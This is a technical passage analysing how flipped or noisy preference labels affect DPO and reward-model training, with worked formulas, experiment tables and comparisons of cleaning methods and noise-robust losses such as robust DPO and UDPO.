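In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived the same factor for a version of DPO whose loss corrects for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. This version needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to get the same guarantee as ordinary DPO on clean data.

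They also tested ordinary DPO on an easy task. GPT-2 Large, a model with less than a billion parameters, was trained on 10,000 pairs to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored its continuations from 0 to 1. Training on clean pairs gave an average score of 0.99. With 40% of the pairs reversed, the score was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 steps on. By the factor above, those 10,000 pairs were equivalent to only 400 clean ones, which was apparently enough to learn most of this simple preference, but not to learn it steadily.

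The factor is an upper limit on what a noisy pair is worth. Xu and colleagues, who derive it for DPO, measure worth by Fisher information, which determines how precisely one can estimate the model's parameters from the labels. For a pair whose correct labels favour one response with probability $\mu$, the exact ratio is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \, \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tilde\mu(1-\tilde\mu)}$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is that probability after the flips. The fraction is 1 when $\mu$ is 50% and smaller otherwise. At 20% noise, a pair is worth 0.36 of a clean one if $\mu$ is 50%, 0.17 if it is 90%, and 0.02 if it is 99%. What separates a strong preference from a very strong one is how rarely the labels go the other way, and random flips hide those rare exceptions. Learning only which response is better takes far fewer labels.

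### Adding noisy pairs to clean ones

Xu and colleagues use the factor to explain why CoAct, their method of combining a few checked pairs with many that the model labels itself, should beat training on the checked pairs alone. Let $N_o$ be the number of clean pairs, $N_a$ the number of self-labelled ones and $\varepsilon$ the noise rate of the latter. The gap is how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one. Their theorem states that

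$$\frac{\text{gap with clean pairs only}}{\text{gap with both}} \ge \sqrt{1 + \frac{N_a(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

With 300 clean pairs and 3,000 self-labelled pairs at 20% noise, the noisy pairs are equivalent to 1,080 clean ones, and the right-hand side is $\sqrt{1 + 1080/300} \approx 2.1$. The gap would shrink by more than half. CoAct's real datasets had fewer self-labelled pairs. In its last round with Llama on GSM8K, it had 734 of them beside the 300 checked pairs, and GPT-5's labels matched about 81% of the marked orders. Treating the other 19% as noise gives a ratio of about 1.4.

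The proof supports a weaker statement than the theorem. It derives an upper bound on each gap and divides one bound by the other, but this doesn't give a lower bound on the ratio of the gaps. It also treats the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as exact after showing only that it is an upper bound. If correct labels favoured one response 90% of the time, the same 3,000 pairs would be equivalent to about 505 clean ones, and the figure would fall from 2.1 to 1.6. Finally, the likelihood in the proof includes the noise rate, but CoAct's training loss does not.

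The most doubtful assumption is that errors are symmetric, so that every pair has the same chance of being reversed. Suppose instead that 600 of the 3,000 pairs are reversed because the model makes a systematic error on one type of problem. The noise rate is still 20% and the formula still gives 2.1. But every label on that type of problem is wrong, so adding more pairs of that type only reinforces the error. The other 2,400 pairs are correct. Labels that a model generates for itself probably contain many errors of this kind. Xu and colleagues' own method for finding confident mistakes depends on those mistakes clustering in unfamiliar problems.

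### Experiments with random errors

Gao and colleagues ran an early systematic test of noise in DPO. They trained their 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering users helpfully. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, which they grouped at random into four pairs. The gold reward model gave the correct order, and they then added errors in one of three ways:

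- Random noise reversed each pair with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\gamma)$, where the gap is the difference in gold scores and a higher $\gamma$ means more errors. Close pairs were therefore reversed more often than clear ones.
- Gaussian noise added a normally distributed error to each score before comparing the two.

Each experiment was repeated 5 to 10 times and measured the win rate, which is how often the gold reward model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Below a noise rate of 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise, but did slightly worse than the starting model at 50%.

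The worth of a noisy pair helps explain this shape. The summarization data had about 93,000 training prompts, so four pairs per prompt would give about 370,000. These would be worth about 60,000 clean pairs at 30% noise, 15,000 at 40% and 3,700 at 45%. A small model may learn nearly as much from 60,000 clean pairs as from 370,000, but a drop from 15,000 to zero leaves it nothing to learn from.

At the same noise rate, the three types of error did similar damage. Stochastic noise might still be milder, since it mostly affects pairs whose responses are nearly equal, but the win rate may hide the difference because it counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. Raising $\beta$ to hold the model closer to its starting point generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. This fits the two-response calculation, in which noise shrinks the majority of labels favoring the better response and a higher $\beta$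 further lowers the model's odds of producing that response.

Later experiments used newer models, and some found larger losses. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 32.1% after training on the original pairs, but only to 25.1% when 20% of the pairs were reversed. Losing 7 points at that noise level is within the range that Gao and colleagues reported, but it is almost half of the 15-point gain from training. Three other runs on the original pairs averaged 31.4%, with a spread of 1.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss.

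Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, compared models trained on noisy pairs with a model that ordinary DPO had trained on the original ones. They used Qwen2.5 1.5B and 80 questions from the Vicuna benchmark. For three published variants of DPO, the win rates against that model were:

| Pairs reversed | rDPO | γ-PO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 46.9% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
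| 20% | 35.0% | 43.8% | 43.1% |
| 30% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 33.8% |

With 80 questions and one run per cell, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, but all three columns fall steeply. Two other methods that try to identify wrong pairs showed no such decline. These losses look worse than those of Gao and colleagues because the models were compared with the DPO model rather than with their own starting points. Qwen won only 5% of comparisons with the DPO model before preference training, so a model that wins 27% after training on 30% reversed pairs has still improved a great deal.

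### Why some preferences survive noise better

The same noise rate can be harmless for one preference and serious for another. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied this mathematically for DPO and related methods. In their setting there are two kinds of prompt with opposite preferred answers, each answer is a single token, and the model's internal representations of each kind cluster around their own direction. They prove that after a limited amount of training the model makes almost no errors on new pairs, as long as

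$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ here measures how tightly each cluster holds together. The theorem also requires the two directions to be far enough apart.

The tolerable noise rate approaches 50% when clusters are tight and there are many pairs. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 pairs brings it 2.7 times closer to 50%. When clusters are loose, $\gamma$ is small and overcoming the same noise rate takes far more pairs. Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B on sets of statements that each test for one behaviour, and found that accuracy declined at different speeds for different behaviours, in line with these properties of the data. They measured whether the model ordered new pairs correctly, which is easier than writing good responses.

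Results for reward models are similar. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences rather than simple better-or-worse marks. With 25% of the labels corrupted at random, accuracy stayed close to that of clean training, at 80.4% on RewardBench and 65.5% on RM-Bench. Scores on safety questions held up well, while those on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell further. Corrupting all the labels brought accuracy to about chance instead of reversing the preferences, so the corruption evidently replaced labels with random ones. Some of those random labels would have been correct, so the true noise rate was below 25%, and perhaps closer to half that.

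### Errors that follow a pattern

In Wilson and colleagues' GRPO experiments, random errors largely cancelled, while errors tied to response length added up. The same can happen with preference pairs. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. If a labeller reverses 10% of the pairs at random, the longer response is still labelled better half the time. If the labeller reverses the same number of pairs, but only ones where the longer response is better, the shorter response is labelled better 60% of the time. The noise rate is 10% in both cases, but the second dataset also trains the model to prefer shorter responses.

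Cho, Kim and Kim tested this with Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained by ordinary DPO on human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. They reversed pairs either at random or according to length, in a way that favoured shorter responses. The trained models then ordered this share of test pairs as marked:

| Pairs reversed | At random | According to length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
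| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of the pairs by length did more damage than reversing 40% at random. Every accuracy in the last column is close to the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily down the column, so differences of a few points mean little. Length may be an especially easy pattern for DPO to learn. The margin adds up log-probabilities over every token in a response, so a small drop in the probability of each token lowers the total most for long responses.

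This contrast limits Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the noise rate matters more than the type of noise. None of the three types of noise they tested favoured a feature such as length or style, but reward models and model judges often do.

A consistent error can also be harmless if it affects both responses equally. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in how labellers used the preference scale barely changed accuracy on RM-Bench, which stayed between 64.7% and 67.3%. Such a shift probably changes how strong a preference appears more often than it changes which response is preferred.

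### Fewer pairs with fewer errors

A stricter labeller usually produces better-ordered pairs but fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues measured this trade-off for ScPO by changing the number of votes that the most common answer needed before a MATH problem could yield a pair. They trained Llama 3 8B for one round at each setting, starting from an accuracy of 14.5%:

| Votes required, out of 8 | Accuracy margin | Pairs | Test accuracy | Pairs × margin² |
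|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% | 217 |
| 3 | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% | 465 |
| 4 | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% | 585 |
| 6 | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% | 324 |

Prasad and colleagues conclude that the quality of the pairs mattered more than their quantity up to the four-vote threshold. They suspect that the 700 pairs were too few and not varied enough for a model of this size.

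The last column, which is not in the paper, roughly estimates how many clean pairs each dataset was worth. Many of these pairs are gold ties, usually with two wrong answers. The estimate assumes that a tied pair pushes the model in an arbitrary direction, like a decisive pair with 50% noise. If each tie counts as half correct, the overall accuracy is $(1 + m)/2$, where $m$ is the accuracy margin written as a fraction. The noise rate $\varepsilon$ is then $(1 - m)/2$, so $1 - 2\varepsilon = m$ and each pair is worth $m^2$ of a clean one.

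Both this estimate and test accuracy peak at four votes. By the estimate, the strictest setting should have clearly beaten the loosest, but it scored slightly lower, at 14.8% against 15.4%. Its 700 pairs came from problems that the model already answered consistently, so the model may have learned less from them. With 5,000 test problems, though, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so that difference could be chance. The drop from 17.4% at four votes to 14.8% at the strictest setting is too large to be explained by chance.

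Accuracy, quantity and the difficulty of the problems all changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. ScPO's weights also reduce the influence of pairs with a narrow vote gap, and the loosest setting might have done worse without them. Training on 700 random pairs from each setting would hold quantity constant, but not difficulty. Reversing known shares of the pairs in a single set would vary accuracy while holding both constant.

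There is some separate evidence that ties do harm. Cho, Ahn and Yun replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. Their method, which tries to limit the effect of such pairs, beat ordinary DPO trained on the same data by 8.3 points without the added ties and by 18.5 points when 30% of the pairs were replaced. A labeller's ordering accuracy over decisive pairs would be the same with or without the added ties.

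### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better model

The answer depends on how developers use the reward model. The simplest use is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the language model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. If quality and scoring errors are normally distributed and independent, a reward model with a noise rate of $\varepsilon$ on random pairs achieves a share $\cos(\pi\varepsilon)$ of the improvement that a perfect one would:

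| Ordering accuracy on random pairs | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

Under these assumptions, a more accurate reward model always picks better responses. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 closely tracked best-of-$N$ results. The two tasks are also similar, since most of the benchmark consists of picking the best of four responses.

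The link was weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used several reward models to train language models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In one set of results, the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the trained models' scores ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. Perhaps all these reward models were accurate enough that further improvements mattered little, as in the flat part of Gao and colleagues' noise curve.

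The correlation no longer held when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. Results could then be much worse than the reward model's benchmark score suggested, so Malik and colleagues advise against choosing a reward model by its score alone. A reward model may score responses less reliably when they are unlike those its own base model would generate. This weakness does more harm in reinforcement learning than in best-of-$N$ sampling, because training can steer the language model towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

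Accuracy also leaves out how widely the scores are spread. Consider two reward models that score responses A and B, where A is always better:

- The first gives A 0.51 and B 0.50 on every prompt, so its ordering accuracy is 100%.
- The second gives A 1 and B 0 on 90% of prompts and the reverse on the other 10%, so its ordering accuracy is 90%.

Suppose the starting model writes A half the time and the penalty for drifting from it has a strength of 0.1. Ideal training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{\text{gap}/0.1}$. With the first reward model, this factor is $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$, so the trained model writes A only 52% of the time. The second reward model is less accurate but produces a better trained model, because the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ on nine prompts out of ten and the trained model therefore writes A about 90% of the time.

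A developer could fix this example by multiplying the first model's scores by 100. That wouldn't help if a reward model spread its scores widely in general but gave nearly equal scores to the responses that one language model tends to write. The best reward model can therefore depend on the language model in training, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found in its experiments. Low accuracy and a narrow spread could each limit training. One reward model, built on Gemma 2B, had the widest spread for every starting model and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but the gold reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. The most accurate reward model did not always give the best training results, even when the researchers measured accuracy on the starting model's own responses, so an unrepresentative benchmark can't be the whole explanation.

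DPO uses a reward model's scores only to order the pairs, so the narrow spread in the example would do no harm. The first reward model would order every pair correctly, and the second would reverse one in ten. So benchmark accuracy may be a better guide for choosing a labeller for DPO pairs than for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning, as long as the test pairs resemble the training pairs and the labeller's errors don't follow a pattern the model can learn.

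## Finding and treating suspect pairs

Gold labels cost too much for a whole dataset, so developers use cheaper checks to find pairs that may be in the wrong order. They can then remove a suspect pair, flip it, give it less weight in training or send it to a person.

### Audits of public datasets

One way to audit preference pairs is to score both responses again with a reward model and count the pairs in which the rejected response scores higher. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In four collections (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), 20% to 30% of the pairs conflicted with the scores. They suggest that some of these pairs contain nearly identical responses. A collection of programming pairs had fewer conflicts, perhaps because a syntax error is easy to spot.

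*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead used Cleanlab, a statistical error-detection tool, to find labels that a classifier's predictions confidently contradict. It flagged 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, but 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP.

The figures for UltraFeedback differ so much partly because Pan and colleagues model single rated responses instead of pairs. If two responses deserve ratings of 8 and 7 but receive 7 and 8, their pair is reversed, but neither rating looks badly wrong. Re-scoring also counts every conflict, however small the reward gap, while Cleanlab counts only confident contradictions. A classifier trained on a dataset's own labels also tends to learn their systematic errors, so it won't flag them.

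The high figures have a different explanation. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, and the audit counted 321,600 samples, so it evidently treated each chosen response as good and each rejected one as bad. But these marks only show which response in a pair is better. If the two responses vary in quality independently, the better one is below the overall median a quarter of the time, and the worse one is above it equally often. A quarter of the labels would then look wrong even if every pair were ordered correctly. The share would be a third if the two responses' quality had a correlation of 0.5, and it approaches a half as the correlation approaches 1.

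The checker also makes mistakes, so the conflict rate differs from the noise rate of the labels. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the labeller's, a conflict rate of 25% implies a noise rate of 19% when the checker is right 90% of the time, 8% when it is right 80% of the time, and zero when it is right 75% of the time.

### What each treatment does to the noise rate

Suppose that 10 of 100 pairs are in the wrong order and that the checker is right 80% of the time. It flags 8 of the 10 wrong pairs and 18 of the 90 correct ones. Removing all 26 leaves 74 pairs with 2 errors, a noise rate of 2.7%. Flipping all 26 leaves 100 pairs with 20 errors, which doubles the noise rate to 20%. This equals the checker's error rate because flipping every flagged pair is the same as adopting the checker's labels.

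The rough value of a noisy pair, $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one at a noise rate of $\varepsilon$, makes it possible to compare the treatments. For 100 pairs and the same checker, the number of equivalent clean pairs is:

| Noise rate before treatment | Untreated | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 66 | 36 |
| 20% | 36 | 53 | 36 |
| 30% | 16 | 40 | 36 |
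| 40% | 4 | 29 | 36 |

Flipping suspect pairs is the best option only when the original labels are much less accurate than the checker. Removing them helps little when the labels are already fairly accurate, because most of the removed pairs are labeled correctly.

Sending the flagged pairs to a person works better than either. If the person is always right, checking the 26 pairs in the first example leaves 2 errors among 100 pairs, which makes the set about as useful as 92 clean pairs. CoAct similarly routes doubtful pairs to a trusted labeller. Checking even a small random sample of flagged pairs by hand is useful, because flipping a group of pairs improves their order only if more than half of them are wrong, and in the example 31% are.

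### The PrefCleanBench comparison

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Five ways of flagging pairs came in two versions, one that removed the flagged pairs and one that flipped them:

- GPT-4o scored both responses, and a pair was suspect if the rejected one scored higher.
- Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, gave an average reward gap, and the pairs with the smallest gaps were suspect.
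- Six public reward models voted, and a pair was suspect if all six preferred the rejected response.
- The same six voted, but more than half were enough.
- A language model measured how much the prompt helped it predict each response, and the pairs with the smallest difference on this measure were suspect.

The other three methods only removed data. Two of them selected prompts by topic tags, without looking at the responses.

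Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses of each cleaned dataset and then trained it with DPO. A reward model that had no part in the cleaning scored the trained models' answers. In each cell below, the first figure is the average score after removal and the second is the score after flipping:

| Source of the flags | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
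| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six reward models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority of the six | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Help from the prompt | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

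Removing suspect pairs beat flipping them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while flipping did so in only 3.

False alarms and bad pairs each explain part of this. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Models tend to answer such prompts with something generic or invented, so neither order gives the model being trained a good example. Neither order does so when both responses give harmful advice, either. The benchmark's procedure makes a mistaken flip more harmful, because fine-tuning on the chosen responses also trains the model to imitate the response that the flip promoted.

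Removal by majority vote gave the highest average score on all four datasets, which Yeh and Li take as evidence that several judges are better than one. They suggest that when two responses are equally bad, a single judge keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee splits and is more likely to remove it. But if six models vote at random, at least four vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than a single judge. A simpler explanation is that combining votes cancels some of the individual judges' mistakes.

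The unanimous vote also had a puzzling score on PKU-SafeRLHF: 3.27, far below both the majority vote and no cleaning. It removes only a subset of the pairs that the majority vote removes, so its score should lie between the other two. Either these scores vary a great deal between training runs, or something other than label errors affects them.

Some of the benefit of removing suspect pairs may come from better prompts. Keeping 6,000 prompts with many topic tags raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72 on HH-RLHF and from 6.32 to 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though this selection doesn't use the responses and so can't detect reversed pairs.

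Removal by majority vote raised the score in 26 of 28 cases with seven other training methods. With four other base models, it raised the score every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. All of these scores come from a reward model, which may score answers similarly to the six reward models on the committee. When GPT-4o compared the answers instead, removal by majority vote ranked first on only one of the four datasets.

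Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of the data for methods that need a fixed share to remove. The evidence for that range is weak. They tested four shares with two methods on four datasets, and removing 10% gave the highest average score in four of the eight combinations of method and dataset. On UltraFeedback, removing pairs by reward gap lowered the score at every share, from 4.11 without cleaning to 3.99 at 10% and 3.73 at 40%.

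### Robust DPO

A developer can also keep every pair and correct the loss for the expected noise. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each pair has the same known chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. For each pair, let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{marked}}$ be the DPO loss for the marked order and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{opposite}}$ the loss for the opposite order. Their robust DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{marked}} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

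Take the sum 48 + 27 again, with a margin of 0.3 in favour of the correct answer. The DPO loss is 0.554 for the correct order and 0.854 for the wrong one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the robust loss is

$$\text{correctly marked: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.554 - 0.2 \times 0.854}{0.6} = 0.454, \qquad \text{reversed: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.854 - 0.2 \times 0.554}{0.6} = 0.954$$

Four marks in five are correct, so the average loss is $0.8 \times 0.454 + 0.2 \times 0.954 = 0.554$, the same as on clean data. Ordinary DPO would average 0.614. The average equals the clean-data loss for any margin, because the two terms with the wrong-order loss cancel and the correct-order loss has a coefficient of $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$.

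This holds only on average. A reversed pair still pushes the model the wrong way, more strongly than under ordinary DPO, so similar pairs that are correctly marked have to outweigh it. The robust loss for a single pair also has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. A model that can memorize its training pairs could therefore increase the margins of reversed pairs without limit.

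### When the assumed noise rate is wrong

Developers rarely know the noise rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning $\varepsilon$ on held-out data. Suppose that labellers prefer response A in 90% of comparisons and that 10% of the marks are then reversed, so 82% of marks favour A. With an assumed noise rate of $\hat\varepsilon$, the robust loss steers the model towards a preference of

$$\frac{0.82 - \hat\varepsilon}{1 - 2\hat\varepsilon}$$

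The correct value, $\hat\varepsilon = 10\%$, recovers 90%. Setting it to 5% gives 86%, which corrects for only part of the noise. Setting it to 20% gives 103%, an impossible probability, so training pushes the margin up indefinitely. When labellers' preferences are really divided, setting $\hat\varepsilon$ too low is safer than setting it too high.

As the noise rate approaches 50%, the divisor approaches zero, and at 50% the formula is undefined. At 45%, the formula multiplies the marked loss by 5.5 and subtracts 4.5 times the opposite loss, so small chance variations in the data have large effects. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 at 20% noise, 5 at 40% and 10 at 45%.

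### Label smoothing and bounded corrections

Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds the opposite loss instead of subtracting it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{marked}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{opposite}}$$

With label smoothing, the loss for a single pair is lowest when the model's implied preference for the chosen response is $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 20%, this corresponds to a margin of 1.39, and the loss pushes any larger margin back down. This keeps the model from fitting any one label too strongly, but it doesn't correct for flipped labels. If 20% of the labels on a clear-cut pair are reversed, smoothing moves the model towards a 68% preference for the better response, while ordinary DPO moves it towards 80%.

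Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss called UDPO, which can be written in terms of the margin $m$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\big(\sigma(m) + a\,\sigma(-m)\big), \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary likelihood of a label that is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this likelihood because it is biased, in the sense that its average under flips differs from the clean loss. It is also unbiased in the sense Wang and colleagues use, because the preference that minimizes it is still the correct one.

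The practical difference is in how strongly a pair pushes the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weight on a pair's gradient (leaving out the common factor $\beta$) is:

| Margin in the marked order | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (model strongly disagrees with the mark) | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 4 (model strongly agrees) | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

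UDPO gives almost no weight to a pair that the model confidently orders opposite to its label. This protects a model that has already learned the right order, but it would also make a confident mistake hard to correct.

Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO has the right solution even if the assumed noise rate is too high. Their proof assumes that the correct order of every pair is certain. In the example where 90% of labellers prefer A, an assumed rate of 20% would again push the margin up without limit.

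### Lowering the weight of doubtful pairs

Other methods reduce the influence of doubtful pairs without a noise rate in the formula. Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. GAPO, from Cho and colleagues, tests how fragile each pair's margin is:

1. Shift the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that most reduces the average margin of the current batch.
2. Measure how far each pair's margin falls.
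3. Give less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest, and train the original, unshifted model.

Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the training pairs at random and tracked the weights GAPO gave them. By the end of training, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were reversed, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth, so most of the pairs that GAPO down-weighted were correct. After one epoch, the average weight of reversed pairs was 16.9% lower than that of clean ones, equivalent to cutting the noise rate from 20% to about 17%.

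The trained models show a similar pattern. With 20% of pairs reversed, GAPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.4% for Dr.DPO and 25.1% for SimPO, which has no protection against noise. But GAPO's lead over SimPO was larger without added noise (35.7% against 32.1%), so detecting wrong pairs can't be the main reason for its advantage. Each GAPO training step also takes about twice as long.

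Weighting pairs by the model's own margins or losses is risky when errors follow a pattern. When Cho and colleagues reversed 20% or more of the pairs according to length, Dr.DPO ordered test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO. The model probably learned to prefer short responses, so correctly marked pairs with long chosen responses had a high loss and received less weight.

### How the corrections compare

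Wang and colleagues tuned the settings of each of the main methods and compared them using GPT-5 as the judge. The figures are win rates against the fine-tuned starting model. For Llama 3.2 3B, they are averages over HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries. The last column is for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback without added flips.

| Method | 3B, no added flips | 3B, 20% flipped | 3B, 40% flipped | 8B, UltraFeedback |
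|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.8% | 72.5% | 63.0% | 65.4% |
| Label smoothing | 77.5% | 70.6% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| IPO | 86.1% | 84.8% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Robust DPO | 87.0% | 86.4% | 80.9% | 72.1% |
| Dr.DPO | 87.5% | 86.3% | 82.3% | 65.8% |
| UDPO | 88.6% | 87.9% | 81.4% | 74.3% |

Label smoothing was no better than ordinary DPO overall. Chowdhury and colleagues had found the same in their film-review test with 40% of pairs reversed. Smoothing ended at 0.83, ordinary DPO at 0.88 and robust DPO at 0.99.

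The ranking of the better methods is less certain. UDPO's lead is small, and its own developers ran the comparison. Dr.DPO did well on the smaller model but was hardly better than DPO on UltraFeedback. In the PLC-DPO study, robust DPO did worse than Dr.DPO at the higher noise rates.

Much of the advantage over DPO appears even without added noise. On the Reddit summaries with no added flips, DPO won 72.2% of comparisons, robust DPO 85.9% and IPO 86.5%. IPO has no noise rate in its formula and pulls each margin towards a fixed target. These datasets already contain some errors, but the result also suggests that ordinary DPO pushes margins too far, which would do harm even with perfect labels.

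The corrections helped less with reward models. Using Llama 3.2 3B, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each loss and used them to pick the best of 20 responses. The average win rate was 75.5% with the ordinary loss, 75.7% with either label smoothing or the robust correction, and 79.4% with UDPO's reward-model counterpart.

### A null result for reliability weights

Li reports an experiment on six preference datasets in which weighting comparisons by their likely reliability did not help. The experiment covered more than ten signs of reliability, including the annotator's English proficiency, signs of fatigue, and the consistency of repeated comparisons. On four of the datasets, weighting by the best sign changed the prediction loss by 0.0002 or less. For the other two, the original Chatbot Arena data and UltraFeedback, the paper's table lists weighting as harmful but gives no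 figure, while the text describes all six effects as equivalent to zero.

The outcome was negative log-likelihood, which measures how well a fitted model predicts preferences. Predicting 50% for every pair would score 0.69, so a change of 0.0002 is negligible. But the fitted model appears to be a ranking of the chat models in each dataset, which in one case meant estimating the strength of 53 models from 98,000 comparisons. With that much data for so few estimates, random errors largely average out however the comparisons are weighted. Li did not train a language model on the weighted comparisons. A language model with billions of parameters can memorize individual pairs, so the same errors could harm it more.

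The result is therefore weak evidence about cleaning or reweighting in DPO, but better evidence that an annotator's background and the apparent difficulty of a comparison are poor guides to which marks are wrong. Li found that estimating each judge's reliability from gold labels did improve predictions. Weighting by votes also helped in most of the ScPO experiments.

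## The quality of the chosen response and its distance from the rejected one

Two datasets can be similarly well ordered and still train models that perform differently. In each of four public datasets, a reward model agreed with the labeled order in 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each dataset. Its average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 to 54.0 with TuluDPO, 52.1 with ORPO, 51.4 with UltraFeedback and 50.4 with HelpSteer.

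These collections also differ in size and prompts, which probably explains part of the spread. Two studies from 2025 attribute much of a dataset's value to the responses. One concludes that the chosen responses need to be good, the other that they mainly need to be better than the rejected ones, even if both are worse than what the model already writes.

### The model that DPO aims for

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues work out which model minimizes the DPO loss on a given dataset. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chosen response is $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses are independent.

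Their proof uses calculus, but one can get the same result by comparing any two responses, A and B. Under independence, a pair with A chosen and B rejected has probability $\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$, and the opposite pair has probability $\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. As before, the loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for A equals the share of these pairs that favour A:

$$\sigma\big(\beta(d_A - d_B)\big) = \frac{\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)}{\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B) + \pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)}$$

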